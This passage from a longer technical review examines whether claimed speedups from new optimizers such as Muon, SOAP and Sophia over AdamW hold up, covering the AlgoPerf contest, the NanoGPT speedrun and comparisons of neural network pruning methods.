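Sophia divides the averaged gradient by an estimate of the loss's curvature, so it takes shorter steps where the gradient changes quickly. It also limits how far any parameter can move in one step.

The codebase behind Sophia's reported 2× speedup did not fully shuffle the text, so its developers had tuned AdamW to a much lower learning rate than proper shuffling allows. With proper shuffling and a higher learning rate for AdamW, Sophia's advantage largely vanished. In the Stanford team's tests, Sophia was slightly behind AdamW in the smallest runs and slightly ahead in the larger ones.

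Wen and colleagues do not explain why poor shuffling lowers the best learning rate. Consecutive batches may resemble each other, so that their gradients push the weights in the same direction for many steps. A high rate would then fit the model to the current stretch of text at the expense of everything else. A search over learning rates could not have revealed the problem, because both optimizers used the same faulty data loader.

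### A different ranking at other batch sizes

In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) reached a different ranking at about the same time. They trained 2,900 models, most of them with 124 to 720 million parameters. At 720 million, AdEMAMix and MARS performed best by a clear margin, ahead of Muon and SOAP. AdEMAMix adds a second, much slower average of past gradients to AdamW. MARS corrects each gradient for how it has changed since the previous step.

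Batch size may explain part of the disagreement. A gradient computed on fewer tokens is noisier, with variance inversely proportional to the number of tokens. The smallest batches in this benchmark had 16,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. The standard deviation of the noise is about five times as large at 16,000 tokens as at 400,000. Methods that average over more gradients should help most when noise is the main obstacle. With large batches, noise matters less, and the uneven strength of the gradient's directions, which Muon corrects, matters more. Wen and colleagues give this explanation and attribute the difference in batch size to hardware. They used 128 chips in parallel, which need large batches to run efficiently, while the other team mostly used one to eight GPUs.

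Some of the evidence fits this explanation. On the 124-million-parameter model with the smallest batches, Muon did best in the shortest runs, but AdEMAMix overtook it as training went on, and AdamW closed the gap. But MARS did poorly with 16,000 tokens per batch and rose to second place with 262,000, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Batch size also doesn't explain the ranking at 720 million parameters, where the batches had a million tokens. For that ranking, Wen and colleagues point to the learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002 that Semenov and colleagues had carried over from smaller models. In their own searches on a 520-million-parameter model, Wen and colleagues had found that 0.004 to 0.008 worked better.

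The two studies also overlap less than it seems. Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix, so their results do not contradict its first place. Pagliardini had led the work that proposed AdEMAMix, which is a reason to want independent confirmation of the ranking, though not a reason to reject it.

The original version of Muon applied no weight decay to its matrices and did much worse than a later version that added it. Sophia diverged in long runs with small batches, even at reduced learning rates.

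### Does the gain shrink as models grow?

In December 2025, Qiu, Chen and colleagues replied in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that the shrinking speedup could come from poorly scaled hyperparameters. A full hyperparameter search is impractical on a very large model, so researchers tune a small one and use a rule to adjust the settings for the larger one. The rule can be wrong for Muon even if it suits AdamW.

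They derived their learning rates from the maximal update parametrization (μP), which aims to make each training step change a layer's output by the same amount at any width. Adam moves every weight by about the learning rate $\alpha$. Each output is a sum over all of the layer's inputs, and the effects of these changes tend to add up, so the output changes three times as much in a layer three times as wide. Adam's learning rate must therefore fall to a third. Muon's update has singular values near 1 at any width and changes the output of a square matrix by about the same amount, so its learning rate should stay the same. Applying Adam's rule to Muon makes its steps three times too small in the wider model.

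In the usual form of AdamW, weight decay shrinks the weights by a fraction $\alpha\lambda$ at each step, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay coefficient. If $\alpha$ falls in inverse proportion to width, so does the shrinkage, with $\lambda$ fixed. Qiu and colleagues found that this scaling of the shrinkage is also close to the best for the matrix-based optimizers. Muon's $\alpha$ stays fixed as width grows, so $\lambda$ has to be lowered by hand.

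With both the learning rate rule and the weight decay rule in place, AdamW needed about 1.4 times as much compute as Muon, SOAP and Shampoo at all four sizes from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With constant settings, the speedup shrank rapidly. Changing only one of the two rules also hurt Muon considerably at the larger sizes. Doubling or halving the learning rate and weight decay of the larger models improved none of the four optimizers. The team trained on 20 tokens per parameter in batches of about 130,000 tokens, and expects larger batches to favor the matrix-based optimizers even more.

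This does not settle what caused the decline in the earlier study, because Wen and colleagues predicted Muon's learning rate for each model size from smaller runs. But they adjusted only AdamW's weight decay for size and kept Muon's fixed, because one value had worked well enough in all their tests up to 520 million parameters. Qiu and colleagues warn against this error, which could account for at least part of the decline.

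The Stanford team's later work supports this reading. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) attribute the shrinking gains to constant weight decay. The same update changes the direction of a large weight matrix less than that of a small one, so by controlling the size of the weights, weight decay also controls how fast their direction changes. The team's solution, Hyperball, fixes the sizes of both the weight matrices and the updates. Muon with Hyperball was 20–30% faster than baselines with weight decay on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. However, *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) attributes Hyperball's behavior to a larger effective learning rate early in training. If that is right, a better schedule for the baseline might achieve some of the same gain.

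### Beyond a billion parameters

Wen and colleagues also extrapolated their results to a model with 7 billion parameters. They fitted the final loss for each optimizer as a function of the number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$:

$$L(N,D) = \alpha N^{-A} + \beta D^{-B} + \gamma$$

At 7 billion parameters and the Chinchilla amount of data, the fitted constants give a loss of 2.571 for AdamW and 2.573 for Muon. This is very weak evidence that Muon would do worse, because the difference of 0.002 is smaller than the typical error of either fit (0.003 for AdamW and 0.005 for Muon). With eight times as much data, the same constants give Muon a loss 0.007 lower than AdamW's. The fits also give different values of $\gamma$, 1.732 for AdamW and 1.806 for Muon, although $\gamma$ should represent the unpredictability of the text, which does not depend on the optimizer.

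NVIDIA's experiments are the best evidence from larger models. Khona and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. One had 30 billion parameters (3 billion active) and trained on 3 trillion tokens, and another had 72 billion (8 billion active) and trained on 1 trillion. With batches of 25 million tokens, Muon reached a lower training loss than AdamW on the smaller model. It also did so on the larger one, even though it took fewer steps because its batches were twice as large as AdamW's.

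| Test | 30B, AdamW | 30B, Muon | 72B, AdamW | 72B, Muon (double batch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.6 | 74.9 |
| Coding average | 62.2 | 62.2 | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Math average | 79.7 | 82.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| Common-sense average | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.7 | 83.3 |

Muon scored higher on most tasks, but AdamW was clearly better on math at 72 billion parameters. Without a measured seed variance, differences of less than a point are weak evidence that either optimizer is better.

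The team matched the typical size of the two optimizers' updates instead of searching for the best learning rate for each. Muon's update is an orthogonalized matrix. If it has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, its entries have a root mean square of $1/\sqrt{\max(m,n)}$, or about 0.016 for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Adam's updates typically have a root mean square of about 0.2 before they are multiplied by the learning rate. Multiplying Muon's update by $0.2\sqrt{\max(m,n)}$ makes the two equally large, so both optimizers can use the same learning rate.

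Matching update sizes is a convenient way to get a reasonable setting, but equal sizes may not be best for either optimizer. Qiu and colleagues argue that matching is the wrong rule for transferring Muon's learning rate between model widths. Muon still outperformed AdamW, so a separate search for Muon could only have increased its lead, while one for AdamW could have reduced it.

The clearest gains came with very large batches. AdamW got worse when the batch grew from 25 to 50 million tokens, while Muon continued to train well at up to 75 million. But the team did not retune AdamW's $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\epsilon$ for the larger batch size, and left that to future work. This is a reason for caution, because Nado and colleagues matched LARS and LAMB with standard optimizers after more careful tuning. The Muon run at 72 billion parameters also increased its batch size gradually at the start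 of training, and the AdamW run it was compared with did not.

The study included a dense model with 8 billion parameters, close to the size in Wen and colleagues' prediction, but used it to examine a problem with SOAP. The public implementation updates its rotation only about every 10 steps and leaves out the current gradient. This caused temporary loss spikes on a 621-million-parameter model, but at 8 billion parameters training diverged and the result was far worse than AdamW's. Updating the rotation at every step with the current gradient, which small models had not needed, fixed the problem. A modified SOAP then did slightly better than Muon on a 30-billion-parameter model.

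### What is agreed and what is open

Pretraining loss at equal data is the best measure for comparing these studies. None of them supports a general 2× speedup over a well-tuned AdamW. Muon and SOAP reach a lower loss than AdamW in most of the tuned comparisons, so part of the original claim has replicated. The teams also agree that weight decay is essential and that each optimizer needs its own hyperparameters.

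The main open question is whether dense models well above 1.4 billion parameters keep a speedup near 1.4×. NVIDIA's results make it unlikely that Muon's advantage vanishes soon after 1 billion parameters, but they don't include a speedup over a separately tuned AdamW, and mixture-of-experts models may behave differently from dense ones. A convincing test would train dense models of perhaps 7 billion parameters at several data-to-parameter ratios and tune learning rate and weight decay separately for each optimizer. The ranking of the alternatives to AdamW is also unsettled, because the studies that most favor Muon did not include AdEMAMix.

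### Equal data and equal time

Ranganath (2026) notes in *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey of optimizers, that progress per token, progress per step, progress per second and memory use can favor different optimizers. Muon uses less memory than AdamW because it keeps only one running average for the matrices it handles, while AdamW keeps two. Each average takes about 4 gigabytes per billion parameters at 32-bit precision.

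In the tests by Akhtar and colleagues described earlier, Muon won every comparison at equal data. At equal time, however, AdamW had the lower average loss over training on both language models, though the gap was smaller at the end. AdamW's final loss was 3.6% lower on the 18-million-parameter model and 0.7% lower on the 34-million-parameter model, and the second difference could be due to chance.

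A rough count of operations shows why such small tests are hard on Muon. For a square matrix of width $d$ and a batch of $B$ tokens, the forward and backward passes take about $6Bd^2$ operations. One Newton–Schulz iteration takes three matrix multiplications, or about $6d^3$ operations, so five take $30d^3$. The extra work as a share of the normal work is

$$\frac{30d^3}{6Bd^2} = \frac{5d}{B}$$

With $d = 384$ and $B = 4{,}096$, as in the larger language model, this is 47%. With $d = 1{,}536$ and $B = 400{,}000$, within the range that Wen and colleagues tested, it is about 2%. The formula omits the time lost to moving data between processors and to inefficient code, which can be substantial, but it suggests that AdamW's advantage in training time is mainly limited to small models with small batches. Akhtar and colleagues likewise warn against applying their timing results to larger systems.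 They also found that using three iterations instead of five cut training time by 22% and raised the average loss by only 0.7%, though they tested this with one seed.

Muon also depended more on tuning than AdamW did. The team had tried 23 settings for each optimizer on each task. If a user tried one of these at random, the expected average loss would be 13.7% above the best for Muon and 7.5% above the best for AdamW. With five tries, these figures would be 1.7% and 0.4%. AdamW is therefore the safer choice for someone who cannot search over settings, even where a tuned Muon would do better.

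### After fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model, training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. The model learns the new material but forgets some of what it knew. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, tested whether Muon's advantage survives fine-tuning. They pretrained nearly 600 models with 30 to 600 million parameters and ran 29,000 fine-tuning experiments on math, instruction-following and music datasets. For each pretrained model, they varied the fine-tuning learning rate and recorded the loss on both the new data and the kind of text used in pretraining.

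Muon had lower pretraining loss than AdamW at every amount of data, but after fine-tuning it kept its advantage only if pretraining had been short. With a 60-million-parameter model and a math dataset, Muon gave the better combination of learning and remembering after 2.4 billion tokens of pretraining, and AdamW did after longer pretraining. The amount of data at which AdamW became better fell from 320 tokens per parameter in the smallest models to 10 in the largest. Ten is half the Chinchilla ratio, so on this dataset AdamW would be the better choice for a 600-million-parameter model even with a standard amount of data.

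Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the reversal, which also appeared when the team chose the pretraining hyperparameters that gave the best result after fine-tuning. The team also fine-tuned the Muon models with both optimizers, but the AdamW models only with AdamW.

Li and colleagues suggest that Muon's predictions become easier to disturb. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. They measure how far the correct token's logit $z_c$ lies above the others, relative to how widely the others are spread:

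$$\rho = \frac{z_c - \mathrm{mean}_{j\neq c}(z_j)}{\mathrm{sd}_{j\neq c}(z_j)}$$

If the correct token has a logit of 12 and the others average 2 with a standard deviation of 2.5, $\rho$ is 4. A higher $\rho$ means a random disturbance of the logits is less likely to rank a wrong token first. Models trained with Muon had a higher $\rho$ than those trained with AdamW after short pretraining, but a lower one after long pretraining. The team also proved a similar trend for a simple memory model with a single weight matrix. As the number of stored facts grows, the ratio of $\rho$ under gradient descent to $\rho$ under Muon rises toward $3\pi/8 \approx 1.18$. The proof covers only one training step and replaces AdamW with plain gradient descent, so it makes the explanation plausible but doesn't establish it for real language models.

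The finding matters for all of these speedups because they measure how quickly an optimizer lowers the pretraining loss. If the crossover point stays low in larger models, a developer could save compute with Muon and still end up with a worse model after fine-tuning. So far the evidence covers only models of up to 600 million parameters, much smaller than those that developers such as Moonshot AI have trained with variants of Muon.

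## Contests and fixed time budgets

In most of the comparisons so far, the team running the tests chose the tasks, the baseline and the settings for other people's methods. A contest fixes the rules first and lets supporters of each method enter it with the settings they think best, so a loss is harder to blame on how the method was tested.

### The rules of AlgoPerf

Dahl, Schneider and colleagues designed the AlgoPerf benchmark because they thought the lack of a convincing way to compare training algorithms had stalled progress (*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, 2023). *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first AlgoPerf competition.

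Entrants supplied code that updates the parameters, sets up the optimizer, picks training examples and chooses a batch size. The code had to train eight models that entrants could not change, for tasks such as image classification, speech recognition, translation and predicting clicks on ads, until each reached a set validation score. All runs used the same type of eight-GPU machine, and only the time to reach the target counted.

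In the tuned track, the organizers ran five hyperparameter settings from each entrant's list or search range and used the fastest result. In the self-tuning track, an entry got one run, so any time it spent on tuning counted toward its total. The organizers repeated everything with five seeds and used the median.

The contest organizers also drew six variants of the tasks after entries closed, such as ones with a different activation function or type of normalization. An entry that failed a variant lost its score on the original task.

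The final score rewards speed and reliability together. If $r_w$ is an entry's time on task $w$ divided by the fastest entry's time, the scoring rule for $n$ tasks amounts to

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{w=1}^{n}\max\Big(0,\ \frac{4-r_w}{3}\Big)$$

The fastest entry on a task scores 1, and one that takes twice as long scores 2/3. An entry that misses the target scores 0, as does one that takes four times as long as the fastest.

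### Who beat the baseline

Five of the ten entries in the tuned track scored above the baseline, AdamW with Nesterov momentum. The winner, a version of Shampoo from Meta, cut training time by about 28% on average, which is a speedup of 1.39×. In the self-tuning track, only one of five entries beat the baseline. This was Schedule-Free AdamW, which does without a decaying learning rate and uses a running average of the weights instead, and it saved about 8%. Another version of it came second in the tuned track, about 2% slower than Shampoo. (The abstract counts 18 submissions, three more than the tables list apart from the baselines.)

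Shampoo's win is good evidence that a matrix-based optimizer can save time as well as steps, and not only on language models. But it was the fastest entry on only two of the eight tasks, and on translation it took more than twice as long as the fastest entry. No entry reached all eight targets. The 28% was calculated as if an entry that missed a target had reached it exactly at the time limit, so it is only a rough estimate.

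Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, reported a later self-tuning round with 13 entries and nine tasks, now including a language model. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW won. An entry labeled AdEMAMix came second, but it was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. Its slow average of past gradients had little influence because it was phased in over 500,000 steps, while the tasks were planned for at most 113,000. An entry that used the slow average properly came twelfth. The first competition's baseline came fourth, Muon sixth and Lion eleventh.

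Muon's rank is mostly due to missed targets. It was the fastest entry on two of the four tasks it completed, and it rose to first place when the organizers made every target 12% easier. But easing every target by the same percentage helps more on some tasks than on others. With targets 10% easier, the old baseline needed only 5% of its usual time for click prediction but 75% for language modeling.

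The organizers also tried 100 settings each for Muon and for AdamW with Nesterov momentum, and measured speed as the time budget divided by the time to reach the target (extrapolating some runs). With the best single setting for all nine tasks, Muon averaged 0.93 and AdamW 0.99. With the best setting for each task, Muon was 1.31 times as fast as AdamW (1.97 against 1.51), which is close to the speedup that tuned comparisons found on small language models.

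Even a contest's rankings depend on how each algorithm is implemented. The winning algorithm came fifth when written in JAX, a different software framework. Muon came tenth in JAX, mainly because that entry used different hyperparameters.

### Why gains seen mid-run disappear

In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) fixed the training time instead of the target. They pretrained a 120-million-parameter BERT and T5-Base, an encoder-decoder model, for 6, 12 or 24 hours on a single GPU. To make runs on different machines comparable, they calculated training time as the number of steps multiplied by the time per step on a reference machine.

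"No Train No Gain" tested six methods. Layer stacking trains a shallow model first and then copies its layers to build a deeper one. Layer dropping skips randomly chosen layers during training. Selective backpropagation computes the loss on a large batch but learns mainly from the examples with the highest loss. RHO loss also picks hard examples, but first subtracts from each example's loss the loss of a small model trained on separate data, to avoid choosing text that is only noisy. The other two methods were the optimizers Sophia and Lion. Lion uses only the sign of an averaged gradient.

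Several of these methods had looked good because the learning rate schedule skewed the comparisons. A high learning rate keeps the weights bouncing around a low point of the loss, so part of the improvement appears only when the rate decays. A model in the middle of its schedule therefore looks worse than it would if the schedule had ended there.

A made-up example shows the effect. Let the loss after $t$ hours of a schedule lasting $T$ hours be

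$$L(t) = a + \frac{2}{\sqrt{t}} + c\Big(1-\frac{t}{T}\Big)$$

The last term is the temporary increase in loss from a high learning rate, which here decays linearly to zero. The baseline has $a = 2$ and $c = 0.2$. The new method ends slightly worse, with $a = 2.02$, but it takes smaller steps, so a high learning rate raises its loss less, with $c = 0.05$.

| Hours | Baseline, 24-hour schedule | New method, 24-hour schedule | Baseline, 12-hour schedule |
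|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.966 | 2.874 | 2.916 |
| 12 | 2.677 | 2.622 | 2.577 |
| 18 | 2.521 | 2.504 | – |
| 24 | 2.408 | 2.428 | – |

After 12 hours, the new method leads by 0.055. The baseline takes almost two more hours to reach the new method's 12-hour result, so the new method appears to be 1.15× faster. But the baseline overtakes it at 20.8 hours and finishes ahead. The baseline would also have led at 12 hours if its schedule had ended then.

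The same error can arise when nobody stops a run early. Suppose two methods take the same number of steps, and the learning rate depends on the step count. The new method finishes in 18 hours, while the baseline needs 24. If researchers compare them at hour 18, the baseline still has a quarter of its peak learning rate. In the example, that raises its loss by 0.05, or 2%. On a real language model, such a difference could look like a 1.5× speedup, by the conversion given earlier. Kaddour and colleagues found this problem in the original papers on layer stacking, layer dropping, selective backpropagation and Sophia. In their own tests, the learning rate always finished decaying when the time ran out.

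### Results after 6, 12 and 24 hours

The table gives average scores on GLUE, a set of language understanding tasks, for BERT, and on an instruction-following test for T5.

| Method | BERT, 6 h | BERT, 24 h | T5, 6 h | T5, 12 h | T5, 24 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (AdamW) | 77.1 | 78.3 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 39.5 |
| Layer stacking | 76.8 | 79.4 | 38.9 | 39.2 | 38.9 |
| Layer dropping | 76.8 | 78.6 | 31.5 | 34.4 | 38.0 |
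| Selective backpropagation | 75.3 | 77.9 | – | – | – |
| RHO loss | 75.7 | 77.8 | – | – | – |
| Lion | 62.0 | 71.4 | 20.8 | 30.7 | 33.7 |
| Sophia | 73.9 | 72.3 | 26.7 | 31.5 | 34.1 |

Layer stacking did help T5 when time was short. T5 scored higher after six hours with stacking than the baseline did after 12, so stacking was more than twice as fast at that budget. By 24 hours the advantage was gone. With BERT, stacking scored 1.1 points above the baseline at 24 hours, but the baseline varied by that much between seeds, and the two were level on SuperGLUE. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence of a gain at 24 hours, though it cannot rule out a small one.

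The two selection methods did poorly partly because choosing examples takes time. Selective backpropagation made training take about 1.7 times as long, and RHO loss about 5.3 times. But even when Kaddour and colleagues did not count this extra time in a 12-hour test, neither method clearly beat the baseline. RHO loss had a slightly lower validation loss (2.19 against 2.21) but a lower GLUE score, and selective backpropagation gained almost nothing.

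Lion and Sophia have the worst results in the table, but those results are also the least convincing. Both optimizers were numerically unstable in the team's usual number format, and Lion's six-hour BERT score had a standard deviation of 13.7 points across three seeds. In the later Stanford retest, Sophia performed about as well as AdamW. The large deficits probably come from a poor fit with these training setups, but they still show that swapping in a new optimizer won't necessarily save time.

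### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is more encouraging because many small improvements have added up. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) is an open list of record times for training a language model to a validation loss of 3.28 on a web text dataset, using eight H100 GPUs. The baseline has 124 million parameters and takes 45 minutes. Contestants may change almost anything except the data.

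METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that 36 contributors had set 77 records by March 2026 and cut the time to 1.43 minutes. This was a 31-fold speedup, with an average gain of about 4.6% per record. In June, Wang (2026) reported that an AI research system had achieved a time of 77.34 seconds.

The first improvement, a better learning rate and a newer way of encoding token positions, cut the training time from 45 to 31.4 minutes. Muon, the most famous invention to come out of the contest, then cut it to 24.9 minutes, and refinements a week later cut it to 22.3, for a combined speedup of 1.41×. Updating the baseline therefore sped up training about as much as Muon and the refinements did.

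METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0 to adapted ideas and 1.6 to new ones. Some of the gains were pure engineering, such as switching to a newly released attention library, which cut the time from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes. But at least for the first 21 records, the main reason for the speedup was that the models learned much more from each token. The time fell 15-fold, while the number of training tokens fell nearly 14-fold, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion.

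A record needs enough runs to show, at $p < 0.01$, that the average loss is at most 3.28. With $n$ runs, a mean loss of $\bar L$ and a standard deviation of $s$, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{3.28 - \bar L}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

By May 2026, the margins had become small. In *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026), three students removed the part of each attention output that repeats the token's own value vector, with a learned strength for each attention head. This let them cut training from 1,440 to 1,410 steps and save about 0.6 seconds. Ten runs averaged a validation loss of 3.27865 with a standard deviation of 0.00105, which gives $t = 4.1$ and $p \approx 0.001$. Without the change, ten runs of 1,410 steps averaged 3.28316 and missed the target.

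The record list leaves out most failures. The students tried a couple of dozen ideas, and most made results worse, including AdEMAMix, Dion and a schedule-free version of Adam, the approach that won AlgoPerf's self-tuning track. djdumpling suspects that such optimizers need more than about 1,500 steps for their slow averages to become useful. Existing components are also hard to replace because contestants have tuned them for months, whereas an addition only has to be better than nothing. A method can therefore fail in the speedrun and still be useful elsewhere.

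It is also hard to tell from the list how much each change contributes. In *modded-nanoGPT-remixed*, flukeskywalker notes that the improvements range from software upgrades to new architectures, and rearranges them to build stronger plain baselines.

### Fitting the contest

Inventors don't choose the baselines for their own methods in these contests, which removes the most common source of inflated speedups. But the organizers are not entirely neutral. Google researchers helped run AlgoPerf and also entered it, and a co-author of the first results paper was on Meta's winning team. According to MLCommons' *AlgoPerf* results page, the organizers barred some entries from prize money for this reason, including those from organizations affiliated with the chairs.

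The greater risk is that entrants fit their methods to the tasks. AlgoPerf's entrants knew the original tasks, targets and time limits in advance, which is more than anyone knows about a new problem. The contest added surprise variants of these tasks to discourage overfitting. Leaving them out of the scoring would have changed only the order of two entries, so there is little sign that the leaders depended on details of the known models. But the variants differed only slightly from the originals, and their presence may have deterred entrants from overfitting. Because the variants were costly, Kasimbeg and colleagues proposed replacing them with one or two ordinary tasks.

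The speedrun has only one task, so the best check is whether its changes work on larger models. Jordan scaled the October 2024 version to 1.5 billion parameters and matched GPT-2 of that size on a common-sense test for $233, compared with $576 for an earlier replication. That is a 2.5-fold saving, while at the original size the same version was about 3.5 times as fast as the baseline. The measures differ, but much of the gain seems to have carried over. Muon was later used to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. In January 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Andrej Karpathy, the creator of NanoGPT, as saying he had beaten GPT-2's score on a broader set of tests for about $73, partly with improvements from the speedrun.

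The 1.5-billion-parameter test included only the tricks from the first few records. Jordan expects some later changes, such as the cap on the size of the model's output scores, to fail at scale.

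## Pruning methods against simple magnitude pruning

Pruning removes parts of a network so that it needs less memory or computation to run. The simplest rule, magnitude pruning, deletes the weights closest to zero. Researchers have proposed dozens of more elaborate rules, but when other teams tested some of them on larger networks, magnitude pruning usually did about as well. However, if a large language model isn't retrained after pruning, magnitude pruning can ruin it in cases where newer rules do little damage.

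### What pruning removes

Pruning replaces the weights $W$ with $M\odot W$, where the mask $M$ is 0 for each deleted weight and 1 for each kept weight. Sparsity is the share of weights deleted, so a network at 90% sparsity keeps one weight in ten. Deleting weights usually lowers accuracy, but retraining the remaining ones recovers much of the lost accuracy. Many methods alternate between pruning and retraining several times.

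Unstructured pruning can delete any individual weight. It preserves accuracy best, but the zeros are scattered, and standard hardware saves little time by skipping them. Structured pruning deletes whole neurons, layers or channels (the separate feature maps inside an image network), which leaves a smaller network that runs faster on any machine. A compromise called 2:4 sparsity deletes two of every four neighboring weights, a pattern that some NVIDIA chips can process faster. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, found that this pattern made a language model's matrix multiplications about 1.6× as fast, but a whole 7-billion-parameter model only 1.24× as fast.

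### Magnitude, curvature and timing

Magnitude pruning scores each weight by $|w_i|$ and removes the weights with the lowest scores. It needs no data and almost no computation. But a small weight can still matter if the loss is very sensitive to it.

Optimal Brain Damage, which Yann LeCun and colleagues proposed in 1989, takes this sensitivity into account. If every weight changes by a small amount $\delta_i$, the loss changes by about

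$$\Delta L \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\,\delta_i\,\delta_j$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $H$, the Hessian, holds the second derivatives of the loss. In a fully trained network the gradient is close to zero, so the first sum drops out. Optimal Brain Damage also ignores interactions between weights and keeps only the terms with $i=j$. Deleting weight $i$ means $\delta_i = -w_i$, which gives the score

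$$q_i = \frac{1}{2}\,H_{ii}\,w_i^2$$

Optimal Brain Damage scores each weight by $H_{ii}w_i^2/2$ and deletes those with the lowest scores. A weight of 0.5 with curvature $H_{ii} = 0.1$ scores 0.0125, and a weight of 0.2 with curvature 2 scores 0.04, so Optimal Brain Damage deletes the larger weight, while magnitude pruning deletes the smaller one. If all weights had the same curvature, the two rules would agree. Optimal Brain Surgeon, from 1993, also accounts for interactions between weights and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each deletion.

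The timing of pruning also matters. Zhu and Gupta (2017), in *To prune, or not to prune*, raised the sparsity gradually during training:

$$s_t = s_{\text{end}} + (s_{\text{start}} - s_{\text{end}})\left(1-\frac{t-t_0}{n\,\Delta t}\right)^3$$

Pruning begins at step $t_0$ and repeats $n$ times at intervals of $\Delta t$ steps, while sparsity rises from $s_{\text{start}}$ (usually 0) to $s_{\text{end}}$. With a target of 80%, sparsity reaches 46% after a quarter of the period, 70% after half and 79% after three quarters. Most deletions therefore happen early, when many weights are redundant, and the network has time to recover from the later ones. The schedule has to suit the learning rate. If the rate is already very low, the network cannot recover from pruning, and if it is too high, the weights are still changing too much to tell which ones matter.

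With this schedule, pruning half of an image network's weights lowered its ImageNet accuracy only from 78.1% to 78.0%. Pruning 87.5% of them lowered it to 74.6%. Zhu and Gupta also pruned a MobileNet, a network designed to be small, to 0.46 million weights. The pruned network scored 61.8%, while an unpruned MobileNet with the same number of weights scored 50.6%. The weight count doesn't include the memory needed to record where the remaining weights are.

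### Elaborate methods on larger networks

In *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) tested two methods that had produced the best results on small datasets. Variational dropout adds random noise to each weight during training, learns how much noise each one tolerates, and deletes the weights that tolerate the most. L0 regularization gives each weight a random on-off gate and adds a penalty to the loss for every gate that stays open. The team applied both methods and magnitude pruning to a translation transformer and to ResNet-50, a standard image network with about 25 million parameters. They gave every method the same number of training steps and tuned each one extensively, running more than 4,000 experiments in total.

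On the transformer, L0 regularization and variational dropout did best at low and medium sparsity, and magnitude pruning did best at high sparsity. Magnitude pruning trained 1.24 times as fast as L0 regularization and 1.65 times as fast as variational dropout. In hundreds of runs on ResNet-50, L0 regularization either removed no weights or left a network that did little better than guessing. Variational dropout matched or beat magnitude pruning on ResNet-50 and kept accuracy above 70% with less than 4% of the weights. But each variational dropout run took 312 accelerator-hours (9.75 hours on 32 accelerators), compared with 100 for magnitude pruning.

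Variational dropout learned to prune the first and last layers less, whereas the team's magnitude pruning removed the same share of weights from every layer, leaving only 188 in the first layer at 98% sparsity. Gale and colleagues easily copied this advantage by leaving the first layer intact and limiting the last to 80% sparsity. With 50% more training steps as well, magnitude pruning beat variational dropout at all but the highest sparsities. At 80% sparsity it reached 76.52% accuracy, against 76.69% for the unpruned network. This was a new best result, 0.41 points above a method that used reinforcement learning to decide how much to prune from each layer.

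The final comparison slightly favors magnitude pruning, because neither variational dropout nor the unpruned network got the longer training. Even with the extra training steps, magnitude pruning would have used about half as much compute as variational dropout.

### Eighty-one papers and no ranking

In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) collected the published results of 81 papers but could not rank the pruning methods, because too few papers tested on the same datasets and architectures. The papers used 49 datasets and 132 architectures in 195 combinations. The most common combination, the image network VGG-16 on ImageNet, appeared in only 22 papers. Three of the six most common combinations used MNIST, whose images even simple models classify with over 99% accuracy.

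More than a quarter of the papers compared their method with no earlier pruning method, and another quarter compared it with just one. Dozens of the methods were never used as a comparison in any later paper. On the four most common combinations of dataset and network other than those using MNIST, only one published result included any measure of spread. Papers also disagreed about how many operations it takes to run AlexNet, with figures ranging from 371 million to 1.5 billion.

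Differences in retraining could easily hide a gain, and a better retraining recipe could make a mediocre pruning rule look like an advance. Published results for magnitude pruning on ResNet-50 differed from each other almost as much as the results of entirely different methods did.

Blalock and colleagues also pruned more than 800 networks with shared code. Magnitude pruning usually did better than a rule that multiplies each weight by its gradient, and random pruning did worst. But on one VGG network, the gradient rule did best when the network was compressed less than tenfold. At 16-fold compression, the same rule gave 88% accuracy with one random seed and 61% with another.

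Many papers try to correct for different starting networks by reporting the change in accuracy, but this can fail. In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of ResNet-56 with different learning rates and pruned each in two ways, comparing weights either across the whole network or only within each layer. Within either copy, layer-by-layer pruning never beat whole-network pruning. But judged by change in accuracy, layer-by-layer pruning of one copy seemed better than whole-network pruning of the other.

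The elaborate rules may still be useful. The papers consistently found that pruning works and that many rules beat random deletion at high sparsity. But after three decades of research, nobody could tell from the literature how much the newer rules had improved pruning.

### Training the small network from scratch

A pruned network should also be compared with a network of the same shape trained from random weights. In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) made this comparison for six structured methods and for unstructured magnitude pruning. The smaller network needs less computation per pass through the data, so they trained it once for as many passes as the large network and once for longer, up to the same total computation. On ImageNet, they limited the longer run to twice as many passes. The table gives some of the ImageNet accuracies.

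| Method and network | Pruned and fine-tuned | From scratch, equal passes | From scratch, more passes |
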